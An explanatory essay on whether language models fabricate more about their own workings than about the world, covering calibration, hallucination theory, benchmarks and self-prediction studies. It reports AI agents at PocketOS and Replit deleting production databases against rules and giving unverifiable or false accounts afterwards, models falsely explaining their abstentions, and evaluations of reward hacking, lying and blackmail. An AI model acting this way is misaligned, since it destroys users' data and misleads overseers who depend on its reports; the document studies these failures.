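# Do language models fabricate more about their own workings than about the world?

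## What counts as a claim about the self, and how fabrication is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks, which produces a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. These systems make false claims in the same tone as true ones. Some false claims are about the world, such as when a model gives a wrong date or cites a book that nobody wrote. Others are about the model itself, such as when it reports a check that it never ran or gives a reason that played no part in its answer.

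A world question is about a fact outside the model, and a self question is about the model answering it. A model that recalls dates very well may still do badly on self questions. Doing worse on self questions could mean that more of the answers are wrong, that the model's stated confidence is a poorer guide to which answers are wrong, or that the model more often guesses when it should admit it doesn't know. A model can do worse in one of these ways without doing worse in the others.

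This matters to anyone who asks a model "why did you do that?" *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) describes one such exchange. An agent (a model that acts through software tools as well as replying) was doing routine work for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, when it deleted the company's database and backups. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked it to explain, it wrote a confession that listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had been trying to fix a credential mismatch. Farrant did not test whether the confession was true. Crane could compare the list of broken rules with the rules themselves. The motive is harder to check and matters more, because engineers would use it to decide what to fix. If it is plausible but false, they may fix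 the wrong thing.

### Where a self-report comes from

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A sampling routine then picks one and adds it to the end of the text, and the process repeats. The higher a setting called temperature is, the more often the routine picks unlikely tokens. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely one.

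When a user asks a model "why did you do that?", the question is added to the transcript and the model continues with a likely answer, as it would with any other question. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that a model given the transcript of another model's conversation would continue it as if it had been there from the start. Its account of its earlier thinking would presumably be just as fluent, even though another model did that thinking.

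A self-report (any statement a model makes about itself) could still draw on the model's internals. When a model processes its own transcript, it recomputes much of the internal activity behind its earlier answer, or retrieves a stored copy, so the relevant information may well be available. But the model doesn't have to use that information, and it can more easily draw on the many examples in its training text of people explaining themselves.

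In late 2024, for example, Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description had six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and the last included the claim that Gemini had "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan attribute the description to mimicry of human self-reports, but allow that parts of it have a loose counterpart in the network. One such part is the claim to have chosen an AABB rhyme scheme, since the rhyme in the opening lines did help cause the later rhymes. A reader can't tell from the six steps alone which ones have such a counterpart.

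People do something similar. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the interviewer raised it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from a theory of what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, and are right when the theory happens to be right. I think another of their experiments makes the point better. Students who read an extract from a novel overestimated how much one passage had added to its emotional impact, and students who had never seen the passage predicted almost exactly the same effect.

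Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to go wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects to the usual reading of the stockings study, arguing that the study tests knowledge of a decision's causes, not of the deciding itself, and that it treats reasoning after the fact as introspection. This objection matters little for someone questioning a language model, since they usually want to know the cause.

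### Six kinds of self question

*Don't Ask* (2026), a study of models' numerical self-ratings, divides earlier research into work on factual self-knowledge, on predicting one's own behaviour and on reporting internal states. A finer division is useful for judging evidence, because different kinds of claim take different evidence to disprove.

| Kind | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
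| Identity and training | "Which company trained you?" | The developer's records |
| Abilities and tools | "Can you open this web page?" | The list of connected tools, and a trial |
| Past actions | "Did you run the tests before you told me they passed?" | The action log |
| Future behaviour | "Would you drop a correct answer if I pushed back?" | Repeated runs of that situation |
| Current internal states | "Is there a particular word on your mind?" | A measurement of activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs |
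| Reasons for an answer | "Did my hint affect your choice?" | A re-run with the hint removed and all else the same |

Records and logs can usually show whether a claim is true or false. A claim about future behaviour has to be checked against a rate, because sampling is random and the same model may keep its answer in one run and abandon it in another. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measures such rates directly. One of its tests counts how often, in each subject, a model abandons a correct answer under pushback, and compares the counts with the model's own forecast.

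When a model gives a reason for its answer, it makes a claim about cause, and testing that claim requires a comparison. Suppose a model picks answer B after a user hints at B. If it picks B fairly reliably with the hint but picks something else without it, the hint probably mattered. An evaluator therefore needs to run each version several times. Even then, the comparison can show only that the hint made a difference, not how.

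Real self-reports mix these kinds of claim. The PocketOS agent wrote "you never asked me to delete anything", which Crane could check against the record of the session. It also wrote that it had acted to fix the credential mismatch. Testing that would require running the same task many times, with and without the mismatch. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a live database. By Fortune's account (2025), it admitted under questioning to running unauthorised commands and to panicking in response to empty queries. A log can confirm the commands but not the panic, which is a claim about an internal state. According to Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, the agent also told its user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback was impossible. This was a claim about abilities and tools, and Lemkin disproved it in a single attempt by rolling back and recovering the data.

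The question "How sure are you that this fact is right?" concerns both the model and the world, because the answer describes the model's knowledge of an external fact. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of cognitive abilities in language models, includes a question of this kind. The model gets a factual question and, in a separate turn, must say yes or no to whether it could answer correctly. A "yes" counts as accurate if the model's answer is right, and a "no" if it is wrong, with five samples per question to reduce the effect of chance. Scoring requires both the true answer and the model's answer. A model could score well by detecting something about its own state of knowledge, or by noticing that the question is obscure, which any well-read outsider could do.

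### When a true self-report is still a guess

Faithfulness is the match between the reasons a model states and the factors that actually changed its answer. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) uses the word slightly more broadly, for any match between a model's self-description and its behaviour. It adds a second property called grounding, which requires the description to arise from the process it describes.

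Experiments by Atkinson and colleagues show why both faithfulness and grounding are needed. They train a model to choose between products such as washing machines on behalf of a fictional character, then ask it how much weight it gives to price, noise and so on. A model might report a heavy weight on price because nearly everyone cares about price. If price also happens to drive its choices, the report is faithful without being grounded, and it would go wrong as soon as the model learned an unusual preference. Atkinson and colleagues therefore draw the preferences at random, so the model can't rely on common sense and a match has to come from something it learned in training. To test for grounding, they also compare the parts of the network that matter for choosing with those that matter for reporting.

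Privileged access is a different requirement: a model must have information about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs lacks. The idea became prominent in a dispute about temperature. Whoever runs a model sets its temperature, so the true value is on record, and Comșa and Shanahan used it as a second test. When they asked Gemini 1.0 Pro directly to estimate its temperature, it mostly responded that it had none. They then had it write a sentence about elephants and use that sentence to classify its temperature as high or low. Its classifications were correct in the examples they print. They count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the model's report.

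Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this is too generous. A person whose temperature was taken while they slept can correctly report a fever after seeing the thermometer, but so could anyone else in the room. Song and colleagues require introspection to use a process more reliable than any available to an outsider with the same amount of computation or less.

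They also re-ran the test on four models from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini families, this time asking for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence. When the prompt asked for a crazy sentence, the models nearly always judged the temperature to be high, and when it asked for a factual one, they judged it to be low, whatever the actual setting. They were no more accurate about their own temperature than about another model's, and no better than chance at either. Because the test covers one obscure setting in models that are now old, it can't show that models lack privileged access in general. The design is more useful than the result, because researchers can put almost any question about a model's own workings to a second model in the same way.

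A generic-subject control is an easier check that leaves the model unchanged and changes the subject of the question. The evaluator asks the model how often "you" would give way under pushback, and then how often a capable AI assistant would. When Blandfort and Pawar put both versions to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, about one academic subject, it answered 0% to both. Matching answers give no reason to think that the self-report is about the model in particular, even when it is correct.

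### Fabrication, error and lying

A fabrication is a specific claim, false or unsupported, that a model states as fact with no sign of doubt. A model that states a publication date with no basis for it has fabricated the date, even if the year happens to be right. If the correct year is 1913, the answer "probably 1912, though I'm not certain" is an error but not a fabrication, because the model expresses doubt.

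Lying requires more than fabrication, because a liar believes the claim is false and intends someone to accept it. To show that a model lied, researchers would need evidence that it had the true answer, perhaps because it gives that answer readily in other settings, and that it gave the false one to deceive. They can at least look for the true answer when the question is about the world, but for many questions about the model itself, it is unclear that the model has one. A model that has absorbed thousands of writers' descriptions of their habits could produce Gemini's claim about reading its poem aloud without any hidden knowledge or motive.

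### Scoring confidence

Counting fabrications requires a way to tell whether a model's expressions of doubt are informative. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models monitor their own performance, distinguishes two properties. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of correct answers. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination, which Liu and colleagues call sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its average level.

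The Brier score, which meteorologists first used to grade weather forecasts, is sensitive to both. Write the confidence in each answer as a number $p$ between 0 and 1, and the outcome $o$ as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the mean squared gap between them:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect, and a model that puts 50% on everything scores 0.25.

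Suppose a model answers ten world questions, each at 90% confidence, and gets six right. Each right answer adds $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ and each wrong one adds $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$. The total is $0.06 + 3.24 = 3.30$, and the score is the average, 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always giving 50% confidence. If the model had given the same ten answers at 60%, each right answer would add 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36, for a score of 0.24. The difference of 0.09 is due to overconfidence, and it equals the square of the gap between 0.9 and 0.6.

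At 60% the model is perfectly calibrated on these ten answers, but its confidence is useless for deciding which of them to trust. Only discrimination can bring the score below 0.24. If the model put 90% on the six right answers and 30% on the four wrong ones, it would score about 0.04. A model can also discriminate perfectly but be poorly calibrated. With 99% on the right answers and 90% on the wrong ones, it would score 0.32, because 90% is far too high for the wrong answers.

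Abstentions, where a model declines to answer or says "I don't know" instead of guessing, should be counted separately. Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinical system that ought to abstain when key information about the patient is missing. The Brier score doesn't naturally account for abstentions, and if an evaluator drops them, a model can improve its score by skipping hard questions. This is one reason factual benchmarks also report a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions. For questions about the self, a developer could also avoid fabrication by training a model to answer every "why?" by saying it has no access to its own reasons, but users would learn nothing from those replies.

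The same arithmetic works for a self question. Suppose a model answers ten multiple-choice questions, each with a hint that points to B, and picks B every time. The evaluator then asks, "would your answer change if the hint were removed?" and the model answers "no" at 90% confidence each time. The evaluator re-runs each question several times without the hint and takes the most common answer, which is still B for six questions and something else for four. The model was right about itself six times out of ten at 90% confidence, so it scores 0.33, the same as on the world questions. If it had stated 60% confidence each time, it would have scored 0.24.

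That common scale lets an evaluator compare the two kinds of question in one model, but the comparison can mislead. Suppose the hints had been weak and only one answer in ten had changed. The same blanket "no" at 90% would then score 0.09, which looks like excellent self-knowledge but could come from a model that never varies its reply. The evaluator also has to check discrimination, which is whether the model gave a higher chance of change to the answers that did change. Even if it did, the hints for those answers may have been visibly more persuasive, and a second model given the same ten questions and hints might have picked out the changed answers just as well.

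## How well models know the limits of their factual knowledge

Models get many facts about the world wrong, so a fair test of their answers about their own workings needs a baseline from questions about the world. The baseline should measure how often models answer wrongly and how well their confidence, or their choice to abstain, predicts which questions they would get wrong.

### Asking a model to grade its own answer

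Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested a series of Anthropic models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Most had been trained only to continue text, not as chatbots. A model first answered a question, such as who was the first president of the United States. In a new prompt, the researchers then showed the model the question and its answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability that the model gave to "(A)" as its next token.

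The tasks included trivia, arithmetic, story completion and short programs. When the prompt contained 20 worked examples, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were right far more often than the model's answers overall. Without examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and was mostly near 50%. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped. If "Thomas Jefferson" comes up twice among five attempts and every other name once, the repetition is some evidence for that answer, but an outsider who saw the list could use it too.

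Kadavath and colleagues point out that P(True) concerns facts about the world, since whether Washington was the first president doesn't depend on the model. To test the model's knowledge of itself as well, they added an output to the network and trained it to predict, from the question alone, what share of 30 sampled answers would be right. They call this prediction P(IK), for "I know".

AUROC is the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher P(IK) than one it can't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On new trivia questions, P(IK) reached 0.86, but it carried over unevenly to other tasks. After training on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.61 on story completion. Its Brier score on story completion was 0.43, far worse than the 0.25 for a constant 50%. Training on all four kinds of task improved the story-completion AUROC to 0.85 and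 the Brier score to 0.11.

Kadavath and colleagues also questioned what P(IK) measures, because a model trained this way could learn which questions are hard for anyone without learning anything about itself.

### Why models guess

Models make up facts partly for statistical reasons. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider facts with no pattern behind them, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. A model can't infer such a fact from other facts, so it has no basis for stating one it didn't see in training.

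Suppose a training set contains 1,000 posts about lunches, and 500 of them state a fact that appears nowhere else in the set. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, implies that about half of new posts from the same source would state a fact missing from the set. If a model imitates the source well, about half of its statements about lunches will therefore also be absent from the set. The model has no way to distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false possibilities vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that half will be false.

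Kalai and Vempala prove that, for at least 99% of possible training sets,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; M - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here the hallucination rate is the share of generated statements that are false, $M$ is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once, and $n$ is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when falsehoods greatly outnumber facts and the training set is large. The proof assumes that no unseen statement is far more likely to be true than the others. Calibration here means that the model generates statements about as often as they occur in real text, not that its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

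The bound applies to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate text. Later training can reduce hallucination by making the model imitate that text less closely. The bound also doesn't cover facts that follow rules, such as sums, or facts that appear many times in the training text. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times, so invented references probably have some other cause.

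Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". They compared generating statements with sorting true statements from false ones. A model that generated only true statements could also do the sorting, using the probability it assigns to each statement. Where the facts have no pattern, a model can only guess when sorting unseen statements, so it gets about 50% wrong. The error rate in generation is at least roughly twice the error rate in sorting, so nearly everything the model generates of that kind is false. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

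Later training could teach a model to abstain in these cases, but often it doesn't. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave a different wrong date each time, although the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. Model A abstains on the other 40, while Model B guesses and gets 4 of them right. Model B scores 64 to Model A's 60, despite making 36 false statements. If each wrong answer lost a point, Model B would score only 28. A guess with probability $p$ of being right would then earn $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, so guessing would raise the expected score only when $p$ is above 50%. Kalai and colleagues want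 the main benchmarks to adopt such penalties, and they made the case again in *Nature* with *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The arithmetic shows that current scoring rewards guessing, but not how much of the problem this causes.

Both arguments matter for questions about the model itself. Text written before a model existed can't describe what that model does, so pretraining gives it little basis for claims about itself beyond what it can learn from its own activity. And a benchmark that scores only the final answer doesn't penalize a model for fabricating its reason for that answer.

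### A benchmark that penalises wrong answers

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark with the penalty that Kalai and colleagues ask for. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed easy or ambiguous ones. One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. The models have no search or other tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

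If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and withheld answers, the two main scores are

$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

Partly correct answers thus count in the denominator of the hallucination rate, as abstentions do.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the best accuracy at 39%. But its hallucination rate was 81%, which means it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, or about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.1 Opus got slightly fewer right, 36%, but had the highest net score, 4.8, because it got only about 31% wrong.

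Scores have since risen a great deal. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released a harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, without the questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its Max setting, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so Fable got about 12% of all questions wrong and abstained or gave a partial answer on about 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 out of 21, or about 57%, give or take six points because the published scores are rounded.

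Fable answered 12% of the questions wrongly, which is how often it would mislead someone who asked it questions like these. The 57% rate covers only the questions it didn't answer correctly, where it guessed wrongly more often than it held back.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its Medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so it gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions, a third of Fable's share. However, Fable takes the top three places on net score, the third with 64. Carbon therefore scored no higher than 64, which at its hallucination rate means it answered no more than about 66% of questions correctly. Carbon gives fewer wrong answers than Fable but also fewer right ones, so the better choice depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

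A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0, and that score would have put it in fourth place at launch. The hallucination rate depends partly on how willing a model is to guess and partly on how well it separates what it knows from what it doesn't, and only the second could be self-knowledge.

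### Confidence in the question or in oneself

A model may abstain on the coal coke question because its own recall fails, or only because the question is obscure, which an outsider could also judge.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the correct answers of Meta's Llama 3 8B can be predicted without looking at its internal activity. They trained a predictor to separate the questions Llama answered correctly from the rest, using only a numerical summary of each question. The summaries came from a separate model with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store many facts. Across six datasets, the predictor's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83. It could have reached these scores by learning which subjects Llama was weak in, or that questions with two options are easier to guess.

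A predictor that read Llama's activations did better. On ParaRel, the dataset where the outside model did best, this predictor scored 0.89 against the outside model's 0.83. When Seo and colleagues tested both on subjects missing from the predictors' training data, the outside model fell to 0.58 and the predictor with access to Llama fell to 0.70. Llama's activations clearly carried extra information, but it may not have been self-knowledge, because Llama is about 350 times the size of the outside model and may simply understand the questions better.

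Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, compared a model with a fairer outsider, another model of similar size. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B at the end of each question, before the models began to answer. They then trained simple classifiers to predict whether one model, the target, would answer correctly. Some classifiers used the target's own activations, and others used those of another model given the same question.

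On full test sets, classifiers predicting whether a model would answer correctly gained no consistent advantage from using that model's own activations instead of another model's. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a classifier could do well by detecting whether the other model would succeed. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the factual questions, the model's own activations did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, closing about 5% of the gap between the best classifier using another model's activations and a perfect score. In mathematics there was still no advantage. The factual advantage was absent in early layers and grew in later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from the model's attempt to recall the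 fact.

This is the best evidence here for model-specific knowledge, but the effect is small. In a version of the test that added a larger model as another outsider, the figures for Gemma on trivia imply an AUROC of about 0.53 from its own activations and 0.50, which is chance, from the best outsider's. The selection of questions also puts the outsider at a disadvantage. If its activations signal its own success, that signal is misleading on every question in the set. But this disadvantage exists only if activations carry information about a particular model's success, so the result still counts against the view that they reflect only general difficulty. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar small effect in 2022, when two models of about equal ability but with different training text were each somewhat better at predicting their own knowledge than the other's.

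### What models say about their own knowledge

A model's activations may contain information that never appears in what the model says. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested the stated confidence of 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks. Before trying each question, a model had to say yes or no when asked whether it could answer it. Moran and Whiting use "individuated metacognition" to mean a model's ability to judge its own chances on a particular question, without first attempting it, beyond what a shared sense of difficulty would explain.

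A single difficulty scale shared by all the models accounted for about 55% of the variation in their confidence on a set of general-knowledge questions. The models mostly agreed on which questions were harder but differed in how hard a question had to be before they said no.

Models with shared judgements could still have some self-knowledge, so Moran and Whiting compared them in pairs. Suppose Claude responds yes when asked whether it can answer a question, and Gemini responds no. If these responses reflect each model's own strengths, Claude should tend to do better on that question. Moran and Whiting measured this tendency with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no relation. The average was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics, and even this weak relation disappeared when they compared only models of similar accuracy.

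The one exception was a set of easier mathematics problems, where the average was 0.072 and held up in comparisons between equally accurate models. This was because models trained to reason step by step often solved the problem while deciding whether they could solve it. That is a sensible way to answer, but it tests an ability by using it, which doesn't work for a fact the model either remembers or doesn't.

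Moran and Whiting also found that a poll of all the models usually predicted a model's success better than the model itself did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the poll's AUROC was 0.75, against 0.62 for Haiku's own yes-or-no answers over 20 attempts. This comparison is weaker evidence than the pairwise test, because averaging many models' predictions cancels their individual errors even if each model knows something the others don't.

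A yes-or-no verdict is a crude measure of confidence, and the models' reasoning contained more information than their verdicts. On legal questions, Gemini Flash's verdicts had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. A simple classifier reached 0.79 using surface features of the question and the model's reasoning, such as how often "maybe" appeared in the reasoning.

Together with the results from Ashuach and colleagues, this suggests that a model can hold a little information about its own recall that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. But the studies used different models, and the activation results come mostly from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so nobody has yet shown this gap within one model.

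### Confidence varies by subject

Even a shared sense of difficulty is useful to someone deciding which answers to check, but it is more useful in some subjects than in others. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, studied this with signal detection theory, a framework from psychology that separates how well an observer can tell two states apart from how readily the observer says yes. Here the two states are right and wrong answers. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, giving 224,000 answers in all. Cacioli took the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer as the model's confidence and calculated

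$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The ratio is the fraction of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that disappears once the model's confidence is known. It is 0 if knowing the confidence removes none of that uncertainty and 1 if it removes all of it.

On trivia at temperature 1, the ratio ranged from 0.15 for Gemma 2 to 0.30 for the version of Llama 3 without chat training. These values are modest but useful. Keeping only the more confident half of that Llama model's answers would raise accuracy from 48% to 74%. Science and technology was the weakest subject for all four models. Gemma's ratio was 0.08 there and 0.28 in popular culture, so someone who had learned to trust its confidence on films would trust it too much on chemistry.

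Cacioli withdrew another finding, that the less accurate models had more informative confidence. This result came largely from an automatic scorer that missed 53% of one model's right answers, mostly because they were inside longer sentences. The corrected scorer still makes mistakes, which matter more for ranking the models than for identifying a weak subject that all four share. Token probabilities are also not self-reports, so a model could be less certain about chemistry than about films by this measure and still write about both in the same assured tone.

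### When the prompt produces the abstention

Abstaining is the most visible way for a model to admit a gap in its knowledge, but a model can also abstain for reasons that have little to do with what it knows. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion that was definitely true or false. When the prompt offered "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. In one response, the model wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

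The extra option made little difference to results on multiple-choice questions, including tests of medical and general knowledge, and its effect on logic problems was weaker in the larger models of one chatbot family. The finding therefore doesn't overturn the AA-Omniscience results, which come from open questions about facts. But comparing abstention rates across benchmarks requires care, because the AA-Omniscience instructions also invite models to abstain, and models may differ in how readily they do so when invited.

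Ling and colleagues then gave the models the same problems without the extra option. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing, and Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could have answered all along. This conclusion is too strong, because a model that could solve a third of the problems and guessed on the rest would also get about 66%. Many of the abstentions may therefore have reflected real uncertainty.

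The models' explanations for abstaining are harder to defend. Ling and colleagues asked them whether they had abstained because they couldn't solve the problem or because it had no definite answer. The models chose the second explanation in 94.6% to 100% of cases. Neither choice mentioned the extra option, which had triggered many of the abstentions, but the explanation they chose was always false, because all of those problems had answers.

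## Experiments that ask models to predict their own behaviour

A model's forecast of its own behaviour is easier to check than its reason for abstaining, because an evaluator can put the model in the situation and see what it does. It is harder to tell whether an accurate forecast drew on information specific to that model.

### Predicting a single answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) devised a test that was reused in several later studies. They asked a model to predict one property of the answer it would give to a hypothetical prompt, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then gave the model the prompt by itself and compared its answer with the prediction.

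Binder and colleagues tested whether Meta's Llama 3 70B had information about itself that an outsider couldn't learn. They recorded its answers to many prompts, then fine-tuned (further trained) Llama and OpenAI's GPT-4o on these examples to predict Llama's answers. On new prompts, Llama was right 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o 31.8%. Because GPT-4o had the same evidence and was generally more capable, they concluded that Llama had privileged access to its own behaviour.

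Two further results supported this reading. When a model's answers to a prompt varied from run to run, the probabilities it forecast roughly matched how often it gave each answer. After further training changed a model's behaviour, its forecasts moved towards the new behaviour, which it couldn't have learned from the original record. But the advantage disappeared on harder questions. Models failed to predict properties of long outputs, and they were no better than outsiders at predicting whether a user's hint would sway them.

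These failures fit self-simulation, an explanation that Binder and colleagues themselves proposed. If someone asks Llama for the second letter of the capital city it would name, the network could compute its answer, such as "Paris", and read off the "a". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts this as privileged access, because an outsider can't recover Llama's answer from the prompt. But it argues that this requires no representation of the model's own thinking, since the model only has to start answering the embedded prompt and report on the result. If models do predict their behaviour this way, they should be able to forecast a short answer that they can compute in one go. They should do much worse at forecasting how a long task will end, or how often they do something across many situations.

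Llama also had an advantage over GPT-4o that doesn't depend on introspection, because models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found that models had no extra advantage in predicting themselves after controlling for similarity. However, the models in that study weren't trained to predict themselves, and the questions were about grammar and word choice, so the result doesn't directly overturn the one for Llama. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models do predict themselves better than other models predict them, because each has access to the concepts it has learned, but that this doesn't show they are aware of their own processing. Concept injection, which inserts a concept into a model's activations, tests for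 such awareness more directly.

Binder and colleagues described their experiments in a post, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*. A reader suggested that when a model's forecast of its own behaviour matches what it does, this might show only that the model is consistent. The reply was that a consistent forecast can still be informative, for example about whether the model tends to seek wealth. That seems right for anyone who only wants an accurate forecast, whether or not it shows introspection.

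*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed, and newer results are mixed too. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own and each other's behaviour if a prompt were different. Training substantially improved each model's predictions of itself, but the other model could predict its behaviour equally well. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an advantage, though for explanations rather than forecasts. A model's own explanations helped other models predict its behaviour more than explanations from a different model family did, even a stronger one.

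### Predicting a rate

Someone deciding whether to deploy a model wants to know how often it will give way to a user or misuse a tool across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar tested forecasts of such rates on nine evaluations. Three use the same multiple-choice questions to measure accuracy, giving way under pushback, and reward hacking, which here means choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points. The other six measure demographic bias in decisions such as loans, use of forbidden tools under pressure, lying under pressure, extreme acts such as blackmail, and two behaviours of an airline service agent (breaking company policy and passing the customer to a human).

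The test has twelve entries from six labs. Six of the entries are small or mid-sized models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested once with step-by-step reasoning and once without.

Each evaluation divides into conditions, such as the academic subjects in the pushback test. Blandfort and Pawar first measured how often each model changed its answer under pushback in each subject, then asked the model how often it would do so in 100 such situations. They scored the forecasts by their correlation with the measured rates across conditions. A score of 1 means the forecasts rise and fall exactly in step with the rates, and 0 means they are unrelated. A model that gives the same forecast for every condition also scores 0.

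The measured rates are noisy. With 20 questions per subject, a model that gives way 30% of the time might do so on four questions in one run and eight in the next, so even a perfect forecaster couldn't score 1. Blandfort and Pawar simulated repeated measurements to estimate the score a perfect forecaster could expect, which they call the noise ceiling. They dropped any pairing of model and evaluation whose ceiling was below about 0.71.

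| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's measured rates |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the same description | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself, given its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as an outside analyst, given the same rates | +0.28 |
| The model, about itself, given the exact test items | +0.24 |
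| The model, about AI agents in general, given the exact items | +0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, given the exact items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | +0.53 |

Plain self-report was almost useless for predicting behaviour. Seeing the exact items raised the correlation to +0.24, but asking models about "you" rather than "capable AI agents in general" made no measurable difference (−0.03, 95% interval −0.10 to +0.03).

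Other models' averaged answers about themselves did better still, with a correlation of +0.35, partly because averaging cancels individual errors, as it did in Moran and Whiting's poll. A fairer comparison checks one model's forecasts against each model's behaviour in turn. The forecasts correlated +0.27 with the forecaster's own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour, a difference of only 0.02.

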